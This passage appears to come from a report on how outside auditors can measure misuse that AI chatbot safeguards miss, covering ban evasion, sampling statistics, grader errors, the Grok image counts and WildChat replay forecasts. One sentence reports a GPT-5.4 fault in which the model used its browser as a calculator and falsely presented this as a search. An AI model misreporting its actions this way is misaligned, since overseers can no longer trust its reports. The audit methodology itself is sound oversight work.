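An auditor with access to company records could study real offenders by taking everyone the company banned in one month, following them for 90 days, and reading a sample of the company's matches between banned users and new accounts to see how many were wrong. Finding banned users who returned undetected requires information that the matching system didn't use. This happened by accident in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI found the perpetrator's second account after the name came from outside the company.

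An auditor could do the same thing deliberately with court records. If they identified 50 people who had used a chatbot again after a ban, and the company had already recognised 10 of them, its linking recall for that group would be 20%. People who end up in court aren't typical of returning users, so the auditor would want a second source. If the two sources were independent, the auditor could also use the overlap between them to estimate how many people both missed, a method known as capture-recapture.

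Wikipedia is one of the few places where researchers can study ban evasion without a company's help, because its edits and most of its records of blocked accounts are public. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, collected 8,551 pairs of accounts in which the second belonged to someone evading a ban on the first. The new accounts resembled the old ones in several ways, and the researchers' software was very good at matching the two.

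That is encouraging for AI developers, who also have a lot of text from each user. But Wikipedia had already identified the pairs, so the software's success doesn't show how well it would detect the people Wikipedia missed. Outsiders also can't repeat the study on a chatbot, because its conversations are private.

Outsiders can observe the price of fraudulent accounts without seeing company records. The higher the price, the more an offender must pay to replace a banned account. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) spent ten months following 27 merchants who sold fraudulent Twitter accounts, typically for a few cents each. With Twitter's help, they disabled 95% of the several million accounts that they traced to this market. Immediately afterwards, about 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were suspended on delivery. Two weeks later this had fallen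 to about 54%, so the merchants were recovering quickly.

The share of purchased accounts that still work is a good measure of enforcement, but buying accounts gives money to criminals, which is hard to justify without the platform's cooperation. Researchers can avoid this by recording advertised prices instead. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, run by researchers at the University of Cambridge, tracks the price of verifying fake accounts on hundreds of platforms. Average prices ranged from under 10 cents to almost $5, depending on the country.

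Prices also depend on demand. The Cambridge researchers found that prices for fake Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by more than a tenth in the month before national elections, presumably because more people wanted them. An account for an AI product could likewise become more expensive because the company improved its safeguards or because it released a better model. Prices can't be used to calculate the ban-evasion rate either, since many people who return open a new account themselves rather than buying one. Prices are most useful as a warning. If a company says it has made returning much harder but the price of an account hasn't changed, it should explain why.

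### Identity checks and wrongful bans

A company could recognise more returning offenders if it knew who its users were. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Users can try again if a photo is blurry or a document has expired, and can contact Anthropic if they run out of attempts. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research and advisory firm Forrester expects the checks to make it easier to connect a user's accounts.

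The case for checking people before banning them is strongest when matches are unreliable. Suppose the improved company in the earlier example receives a million new accounts, each from a different person, and 1,000 of those people are returning after a ban. Its system correctly recognises 600 of them, but also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the other users to a banned person. The resulting 999 wrong matches outnumber the correct ones. Counting them all as returns would raise the published ban-evasion rate from 6% to 16%, above the true rate of 10%.

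If the company banned every match, it would ban 999 innocent people. If it instead asked everyone it matched for identification, and 5% of the innocent ones couldn't or wouldn't provide it, the number of wrongful bans would fall to about 50. The other 998,401 users wouldn't have to show a document, but they would include the 400 returning people the system missed.

Checking all million users' identities would catch some of those 400, but it would place a heavy burden on everyone else. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a leak does more damage when a verified name is attached. Some people have no suitable documents. To recognise someone years after a ban, the company would also have to keep that former customer's identity data.

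Companies also ban people by mistake, as the successful appeals at Anthropic showed. 机器之心 describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. If the researcher had opened another account during those 11 days, OpenAI could have counted it as ban evasion. A fair ban-evasion rate would exclude everyone whose ban the company later reversed.

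Some of the users who complained about the November bans also said they had done nothing wrong. Nobody has verified those complaints, and OpenAI had made no public statement about the bans when the article appeared. Better linking would make wrongful bans more serious, because a wrongly banned person would find it harder to open another account. A company that improves its linking therefore needs to answer appeals quickly.

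Asking for identification seems reasonable when there is a specific sign that someone has returned after a ban, but asking every user is much harder to justify. How strong the sign has to be should depend on the original offence. A weak match probably doesn't justify the intrusion if the ban was for spam, but if it was for plans to hurt people, wrongly asking a stranger for a document does little harm compared with failing to recognise the banned person.

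## How many conversations a sampling audit must check

An auditor who can sample a developer's logs can estimate how many violations its safeguards missed. The auditor reads a random sample of the conversations the safeguards did not act on and counts the violations.

A mystery shopper can't produce this estimate, because the shopper decides what to ask. A random sample contains real users' requests, so each kind of misuse appears in it about as often as it does on the service, including kinds that no tester thought to try.

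The estimate covers only the conversations that the auditor could have picked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, Enterprise and API traffic, and all conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A fraudster might well prefer to use the service in one of these ways, so a violation rate measured without them could be too low for the service as a whole.

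### From nine violations to a range

In the hypothetical chatbot's month of 1,000,000 conversations, the company catches 52 of the 1,000 violations and misses 948, but nobody knows how many it missed. An auditor reads 10,000 of the conversations that the company took no action on and finds violations in 9 of them, or 0.09%. That rate implies about 900 missed violations in the whole month.

Another sample of 10,000 might have contained 6 violations or 14, so the auditor also needs a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. There would be only a 2.5% chance of finding 9 or more violations in a sample if the true rate were 4.1 per 10,000, and the same chance of finding 9 or fewer if it were 17.1. The rates between those two form the 95% confidence interval, so called because at least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For the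 whole month, the interval is about 410 to 1,710 missed violations.

The size of the service hardly affects the width of this interval. A sample of ten thousand conversations gives almost the same precision about a rate whether it comes from a million or a billion. Precision depends instead on the number of violations in the sample, and the auditor has to read about four times as many conversations to halve the margin of error.

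### When the sample is clean

An auditor who finds no violations will estimate a rate of zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no violations in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. *SignalCount* (2026), which covers estimating counts from samples of records, uses 90% confidence instead, which lowers the limit to 2.3/n.

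The rule also shows how many clean conversations a claim needs:

| Claimed violation rate | Clean conversations needed | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100,000 hours |
| Under 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 million hours |

These are minimums. If a company claims a rate under 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is half that, a sample of 30,000 will contain at least one violation 78% of the time. With one violation in the sample, the auditor would need about 47,000 conversations to support the claim.

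Social media companies face the same limit. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that for very rare violations the company often finds too few examples to estimate a rate, so it publishes only an upper bound. For late 2021, Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) gave the same bound, "at most 0.05%" of Facebook views, for both terrorist propaganda and content about suicide and self-injury. A sample of 6,000 views with no violations would be enough to justify that figure. The two bounds probably match more because of how many views Meta sampled than because the two kinds of content are similarly common.

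### Why flagged conversations never show recall

Companies often check the actions they have already taken, because those are easy to find. Meta's *Precision* describes how the company samples content it has acted on and has people decide whether it broke the rules. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision, the share of this content that did break the rules, was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June.

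An auditor could read all 62 conversations that the company acted on and calculate a precision of 84%. That figure would be the same whether the company had missed 10 violations or 100,000. Recall also depends on the number missed, so the auditor needs a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate it. When there are too many flagged conversations to read, the auditor has to sample those too. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines how to build an interval for recall that accounts for the uncertainty in both samples.

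### The elusion test

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for years. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, and often finds them with search terms. Its opponent can't see what the search missed. In an elusion test, the searching side reads a random sample of the documents it doesn't plan to hand over. The share that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

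*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (Favro, 2023) describes such a test in a patent case. Favro was the special master, an expert the court appointed to settle disputes over documents. The company Deal Genius had handed over 54 emails. It then read 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents it had left out and found two relevant ones.

Even an elusion rate of 0.08% can leave many relevant documents unfound. The set of leftover documents had since grown to 662,502, and Favro calculated that about 530 relevant ones remained in it, ten times as many as the company had just produced. The sample had turned up only two relevant documents, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 70 to 2,000. One extra search term then turned up 28 more relevant documents, and Favro ordered the company to review the results of another term.

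Favro also thought the test looked unreliable because the sample contained none of those 28 documents. That criticism seems mistaken, because the sample covered only 0.4% of the documents, and a sound sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. Favro's other criticism was better. The leftover set included many emails from outside the relevant period, and irrelevant material lowers the elusion rate without reducing the number of relevant documents missed.

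A chatbot's logs have far more irrelevant material, since most conversations are about things like recipes and homework. The auditor's 0.09% would easily pass the 2% benchmark that Favro gives as an example of what lawyers might agree on. But with 52 violations caught and about 900 missed, recall is about 5%. The interval of 410 to 1,710 missed violations puts recall between about 3% and 11%.

That range is wide but narrow enough to refute a false claim. If the company's 52 catches were 95% of all violations, it would have missed about three in the whole month. A sample of 10,000 conversations would then have less than a 3% chance of containing even one of them, let alone nine.

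Confirming that safeguards are good takes more reading. Suppose the company had caught 950 of the 1,000 violations and missed 50. A sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain none of the 50. In that case, the auditor could conclude from the rule of three only that the company had missed fewer than 300, so recall was at least 76%. Showing that recall was at least 90% would take a sample of about 100,000 conversations, and even that would succeed only about six times in ten.

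Lawyers' customary sample is much smaller. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that people who quote such a margin usually mean only that they drew about 2,400 documents at random. A margin of 2 percentage points is too wide to be useful when the violation rate is below 0.1%. In the chatbot's case, a sample of 2,400 unflagged conversations would contain two or three violations on average, and one such sample in ten would contain none.

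An AI audit should include conversations that a classifier flagged and a human reviewer cleared, because the reviewer may have been wrong. The leftover set in Favro's order likewise included documents that a search had found and a reviewer had then dismissed. According to an article from ACEDS, an association of electronic-discovery specialists, document reviewers can be biased when they know that every document in front of them has already been judged irrelevant. An auditor can avoid this by mixing in flagged conversations and planted violations without telling the graders which are which.

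### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that graders make no mistakes. Suppose instead that a grader recognises every real violation but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, which would still be impressive accuracy. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, it would flag the 9 real violations and about 10 harmless conversations. The auditor would then report about 19 violations, roughly doubling the estimate of missed violations to 1,900.

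A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening corrects for this:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

- p is the true share of violations among the conversations sampled.
- q is the share that the grader labels as violations.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the grader labels as violations.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of harmless conversations that the grader labels as harmless.

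The formula comes from adding up the two groups of conversations the grader flags, each as a share of all conversations. Real violations contribute p × Se, and harmless conversations contribute (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). Setting the total equal to q and solving for p gives the formula. In the example, q is 0.0019, Sp is 0.999 and Se is 1, so p is 0.0009, or 9 in 10,000.

The corrected estimate is right on average but much less certain. Even if the auditor knows the grader's error rates exactly, 19 finds give an interval of about 140 to 1,970 missed violations, and recall could be anywhere from 3% to 26%.

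In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for AI graders with a calibration set, a group of items whose correct labels are known. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 harmless conversations and the grader wrongly flags one. The grader's true rate of false flags could be anything from almost zero to about 0.56%, so it could have wrongly flagged anywhere from zero to about 56 conversations in the sample of 10,000. When violations are this rare, the auditor needs a calibration set with many thousands of harmless conversations.

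The correction can make a large difference even for more common things. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), an AI grader found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of British police incident logs. The figure fell to 5.0% after the researchers adjusted for errors human reviewers found.

No correction can make up for a grader that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader that flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with customer-service-style agents that carry out transactions. When q is zero, the formula has no flags to correct, so the auditor would need a better grader or human readers.

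### What a second opinion can repair

Expert review is the way to remove false positives with the least work. An expert can throw out the 10 false positives by rereading only the 19 conversations that the grader flagged. But this won't catch violations the grader missed, so someone also has to reread a sample of the conversations it marked harmless.

Having more than one person grade each conversation reduces both missed violations and false flags. Meta said in 2022 that at least two people reviewed every item in its prevalence samples, with a third to break ties, but its current description says only that two people "may" do so. If three graders each recognise 90% of violations and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, then by majority vote they would catch 97% of violations and wrongly flag about three harmless conversations in a million.

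Real graders don't do nearly that well, because they find the same cases hard. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) tested graders at the image-sharing site Pinterest against experts' labels in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. In one policy area, taking the majority of three human reviews instead of one raised recall by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 points. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the harmless items. The test set probably had more borderline cases than ordinary use does, but one false flag in 1,000 is still a demanding standard.

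A second opinion also doesn't help when a rule is ambiguous. If the usage policy doesn't make clear whether a parody of a bank's email counts as phishing, three graders may agree and all be wrong by the standard the company intended. Experts have to settle such cases in the labelling guide, and the auditor should report the rate twice, once with the disputed cases counted as violations and once without.

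Changes in grading can look like changes in misuse. The Post Millennial quotes a Meta report that attributed rises in the prevalence of several kinds of content largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says AI tools will help measure prevalence from the next reports onward. Unless Meta grades some of the same samples with both the old and new methods, readers won't know how much of any change comes from the new method.

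The accounting firm EY carried out the audit Facebook had promised, and in May 2022 it concluded that the company's figures for late 2021 were fairly stated. But EY expressly gave no opinion on how the company identified and labelled violations. It checked the controls and the calculation, so the audit can't show whether the labels used in the calculation were right.

### Reading more of the suspicious conversations

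Most conversations in a simple random sample are harmless, so an auditor must read many to find a few harmful ones. Stratified sampling reduces the number needed. The auditor uses a classifier's scores to sort conversations into groups called strata, reads a larger share of the high-scoring ones, and weights the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its real size.

YouTube uses this method to estimate what share of views are of videos that break its rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, gives a hypothetical example with 4,000 sampled views a day and a true violation rate of 0.2%. The lowest-risk stratum holds 80% of views but gets only about half the sample, while the riskiest holds 1% of views and gets 6%. The estimate typically misses the true rate by about 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to be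 as accurate.

Dobi and colleagues report a larger gain at Pinterest, where weighting the sample by risk scores raised the share of violations in it by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year, with AI graders labelling between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for a typical policy. In a simulation with the most extreme weighting, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the confidence interval was almost three times as wide as with moderate weighting because a handful of items with extreme weights dominated the estimate.

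Relying on the classifier's scores to choose a sample is riskiest when the classifier misses a whole kind of misuse. Suppose it scores 950,000 of the chatbot's unflagged conversations as safe and 50,000 as suspicious, but can't detect a new type of fraud. As a result, 800 of the 948 missed violations are among the conversations scored as safe. An auditor who trusts the scores reads 9,000 of the conversations scored as suspicious and only 1,000 of those scored as safe.

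The sample from the suspicious stratum contains about 27 violations, which implies 150 in that stratum. There is a 43% chance that the sample from the safe stratum contains none. The auditor might then report 150 missed violations and a recall of 26%, five times the true figure. If the safe sample contains one violation, the estimate of missed violations rises by 950.

The method is still right on average over many samples, but an auditor who draws just one could be badly misled. The rule of three gives some protection, because it shows that the safe stratum could contain up to 2,850 violations even if a sample of 1,000 from it finds none. The auditor should report that figure. Leaving out the safe stratum would be much worse, because no amount of further sampling would correct the error. Dobi and colleagues give every item at least a small chance of selection for this reason. An auditor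 could also use scores from a classifier that the developer doesn't use for enforcement, since it may have different blind spots.

Barnett endorsed YouTube's approach, but Google paid for the review, and Barnett didn't have the underlying data or assess the classifier or the human reviewers. The review also gives inconsistent violation rates. The rate is about 0.01% in its conclusion but 0.18% for the latest quarter in its table, 18 times as much.

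### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals, can estimate the total number of violations without a random sample. It needs two detectors that search the same conversations independently:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of violations that each detector finds, m is the number that both find, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the company's system finds 50 violations, an outside firm's classifier finds 200, and 10 violations are found by both. The company's system found 10 of the outside firm's 200, or 5%. If it also found 5% of all violations, then the 50 it found are 5% of an estimated total of 1,000.

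The estimate of total violations is too low if both detectors miss the same ones. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 violations are in languages that neither detector handles. The detectors can then find only the other 300, and their lists will have about 33 violations in common. The formula gives a total of about 300, so the company's recall appears to be 17% when it is 5%. Two classifiers trained on similar data could easily have this problem. If the detectors instead specialise in different kinds of misuse, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

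Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents whose activity logs had gaps, and kept a complete record for comparison. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 live runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 others because of data problems. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that another source of evidence missed. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider, so an auditor looking only at the result would have had no warning.

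*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes that researchers can make the two searches independent by using a random sample for the second. This works better for diseases than for rare misuse. A random sample of 10,000 from all the chatbot's conversations would contain about 10 violations, and the company would probably have caught one of them or none. If it caught none, the formula divides by zero. The elusion test makes better use of the same reading time because the auditor already knows how many violations the company caught.

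Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If two detectors flag few of the same conversations, both are probably missing a lot. If they flag mostly the same ones, they may be good, or they may both be missing the same kinds of misuse.

### Misuse too rare to sample

None of these methods can measure the worst misuse directly. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a month, and in 10 of them someone gets real help with a biological weapon. An auditor who reads 30,000 random conversations will almost certainly find none of the 10. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with as many as 100,000 such conversations in the month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, the auditor would have to read 300 million conversations and find no such case, which at two minutes each is about 5,000 years of full-time work for one person.

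AI graders can read far more conversations than people can, but human experts would still have to check the ones they flag. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 would produce 300,000 false flags in a sample that size.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes a similar objection to testing models before release, since the public may send a model many times more requests than its testers did. It proposes measuring how close each test request comes to causing a failure, then projecting how bad the worst case would be among many more requests. This needs far fewer requests, but the forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond what the researchers observed. It also relies on assumptions about what people will ask, which an audit of real use is partly meant to find out.

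The objection is right about catastrophic misuse, but random sampling is still useful for estimating how much misuse gets through on the real service. Auditors can plant violations to estimate how often the safeguards would fail if someone tried, however rare real attempts are. If specialists send 300 varied weapons requests under secure conditions and the safeguards stop all of them, the failure rate for requests like those is probably below 1%, which no random sample of feasible size could establish.

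Planted requests can't show how many people are trying to misuse the model, or whether they ask in ways the specialists didn't foresee. For fraud or harassment, an auditor can both plant requests and sample real conversations, then compare the results. If the safeguards stop 95% of planted phishing requests but a random sample implies that they catch only 5% of real ones, the planted requests were probably too easy to recognise. For biological weapons that comparison isn't possible, so an auditor would do better to spend the money on more varied planted requests than on reading another 100,000 ordinary conversations.

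## Where outsiders can get a sample of real use

Auditors need access to conversations to sample them at random, but developers keep nearly all of them private. Outsiders can get some material without a developer's help, because some products post their output publicly and some users have agreed to publish their chats. For everything else, they need the developer's records.

### Three counts of Grok's images

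Around New Year 2026, anyone on X could reply to a photo, ask Grok to alter it, and get the result as a public post. Requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before.

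Three groups used the public posts to estimate how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues did this for The New York Times. CCDH, which also ran the test of ten chatbots, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined another 20,000 for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit.

| | CCDH | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January |
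| What counted | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A sample that large has a margin of error under 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images on the estimate of 3 million. That is too small for chance to explain the 24-point gap between CCDH's figure and the Times's.

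Different definitions explain much of the gap between CCDH's estimate and the Times's. The Times counted only women, and Bouchaud found that 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. If the same share of CCDH's sexualised images showed women, sexualised images of women made up about 53% of its whole sample, which would account for half the gap. The Times also called its estimate conservative and used different software to decide what was sexual. Bouchaud's figure for women works out at 43%, very close to the Times's 41%, but this is partly coincidence, since most of Bouchaud's eight days came before the surge.

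The accuracy of the grader also matters. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its AI tool. F1 combines precision and recall, so different kinds of mistakes can produce the same score. The true share of sexualised images could be as low as 59%, if the tool found all of them but about a tenth of its flags were wrong, or as high as 72%, if every flag was right but the tool missed about a tenth of the sexualised images. That range is ten times as wide as the one from sampling error, so CCDH would have gained almost no accuracy by examining 200,000 images instead of 20,000.

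CCDH also classed 101 of its images as sexualised images of children, and estimated a total of about 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Bouchaud manually reviewed the images in which a Google model had judged someone to be 18 or younger, and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the two samples covered different dates, and the reviewers may have used different criteria to tell teenagers from young adults.

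The date of collection can also change the result. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, so a researcher who began collecting that day would have missed the rest.

None of the three counts measured consent. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its 3 million includes images that users created from text alone as well as altered photos of real people. But the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual. The counts don't measure violations of X's rules either, because Grok made these images before X announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok's public account from making images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

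A count of images also leaves out every request that Grok refused, so it can't give a block rate. But on X the requests were public as well. An outsider could have calculated a block rate for real users by sampling requests for sexualised images and checking how Grok answered each one. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image, but didn't publish such a rate. Anyone calculating one would have to decide how to count requests that got no answer, as Reuters did in its test of Grok.

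Public posts can also help outsiders check whether a new safeguard worked, though they miss misuse that happens in private. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. X had limited image generation to paying subscribers a few days earlier, so some of the fall may reflect a change in who was requesting images. Meanwhile, people were using Grok's separate website and app to make far more explicit images in private.

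### Replaying published conversations

Unlike Grok's images, chatbot conversations rarely appear in public. One large exception is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their chats collected and published.

WildChat's users weren't typical. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the service required no account and had different usage limits from ordinary ChatGPT, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. But fraudsters have good reason not to plan scams on a service that publishes conversations. WildChat may therefore overrepresent requests for sexual content and underrepresent requests for help with fraud.

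It is also a poor source for studying repeat offenders, because it identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed a later version with 4.8 million conversations and found such large spikes in daily activity that it discarded all data from September 2024 onward. The study also used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identify people more reliably through logins and cookies, but they can't be made public.

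The answers in WildChat come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so reading them reveals little about current models. But an outsider can take the users' messages and have a current model answer them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed this method, which they call deployment simulation, with the company's private conversations:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep everything before each message and delete everything after it.
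2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. Software searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions counts the violations in each category. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

OpenAI used this kind of replay for its forecast of harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol. To test the method, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at what it had done. For some of the categories that a usage policy covers, the results per 100,000 answers were:

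| Category | Forecast | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the GPT-5 series was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, but it concerned a fault unrelated to misuse, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and falsely presented this as a search.

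The method did best when a model's behaviour changed. Among prohibited kinds of content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct in 7. But across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the model would behave like its predecessor.

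Williams and colleagues also found two mistakes in their own analysis after they had seen the results. One was a copying error that gave the predecessor's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both made deployment simulation look better than it was. The team corrected and disclosed them, but a reader without the raw counts would have been unlikely to find them.

The team then repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of private ones. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast from WildChat would be about 4 or 24, and one from private data about 6 or 18. WildChat did surprisingly well, given that its conversations were two or three years old and came from volunteers. Outsiders also lose little by not seeing the model's private reasoning when they test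 for prohibited content, because grading requires only the answer.

Some errors were much larger than average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were worst for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the conversations in the study had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

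An outsider could check OpenAI's forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce 8.6 harassing answers per 100,000 by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations through the API and grading the answers by OpenAI's standard. Finding 20 violations would mean very little, since errors of that size are common, but finding 300 would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low, provided the API had the same safeguards as ChatGPT.

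Comparing models is easier, because they all answer the same messages and some of WildChat's peculiarities affect them all alike. Even so, rankings based on WildChat were right about which of two OpenAI models was better only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 prompts. They used an OpenAI model to grade the answers and acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Only the other developers could check how well WildChat predicts their models' real violation rates, and none has published such a check.

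A replay tests what a model writes, and perhaps the filters around it, but not bans. The original user's account, with its history of warnings and earlier requests, isn't part of the replay. The developer sees a single customer sending thousands of unrelated conversations, and banning that customer wouldn't show how it treats a real offender. The replay also ends after one answer, so it can't show whether a user who was refused would have rephrased the request and succeeded.

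### An auditor's sample from the company's logs

An auditor needs the developer's logs to find out how often the safeguards miss violations by real users. OpenAI's study shows that a company can examine such logs on a large scale without publishing anyone's conversation. Software removed identifying details, a model graded the conversations, and the researchers reported only totals. But OpenAI's own staff chose the sample and ran the grader, whereas in an independent audit an outsider would choose the sample and check the labels.

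The developer first lists every conversation in the period, recording a number for each one, the surface it took place on, and whether the safeguards acted. The list doesn't include the text of the conversations. The auditor picks numbers at random only after the list is final, so the developer can't leave out conversations it knows the auditor will read.

The auditor should also check that the list is complete. The auditor can hold 100 conversations through ordinary accounts on each surface beforehand, then look for them in the list. If 20 of the 100 are missing, the list probably omits many customers' conversations too. If the company can't retrieve a conversation the auditor picked, the auditor should report it as missing, because replacing it with another would hide the gap.

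The grading can then take place inside the company's systems. The auditor's staff could read the conversations on site, or the auditor could supply grading software that runs there and releases only labels and totals. The company's own reviewers could also grade the conversations, but because their employer benefits from a low count, the auditor would have to reread some of the conversations they graded and mix in others with known labels.

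OpenAI already lets some outsiders work this way. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four organisations that study AI models, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work in a secure on-site environment, which would also suit a sampling audit. However, a thorough evaluation of a monitoring system doesn't require reading a random sample of customers' conversations, so the programme doesn't by itself provide an estimate of missed violations.

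Privacy law is a strong reason to keep users' conversations inside the company. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, reading an identifiable person's conversation counts as processing personal data. The company and the auditor need a legal basis to do so, and they may use only the data that the purpose requires. Information about health, religion and sex life gets extra protection, and people discuss all three with chatbots. Removing names isn't enough, because users identify themselves in what they write. Some WildChat users revealed personal and sensitive information even though they knew their chats would be published.

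An audit that releases only totals is easier to justify than one that hands over transcripts, but auditors still have to decide which users to include. OpenAI's study left out users who had opted out of training, but their conversations usually still exist, and counting violations in them is different from training a model on them. A developer could say in its privacy policy that independent auditors may grade a small random sample of chats, including those of users who opted out. If the developer had promised those users that nobody outside the company would see their chats, it would have to exclude them or have software do the grading.

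### Conversations that nobody keeps

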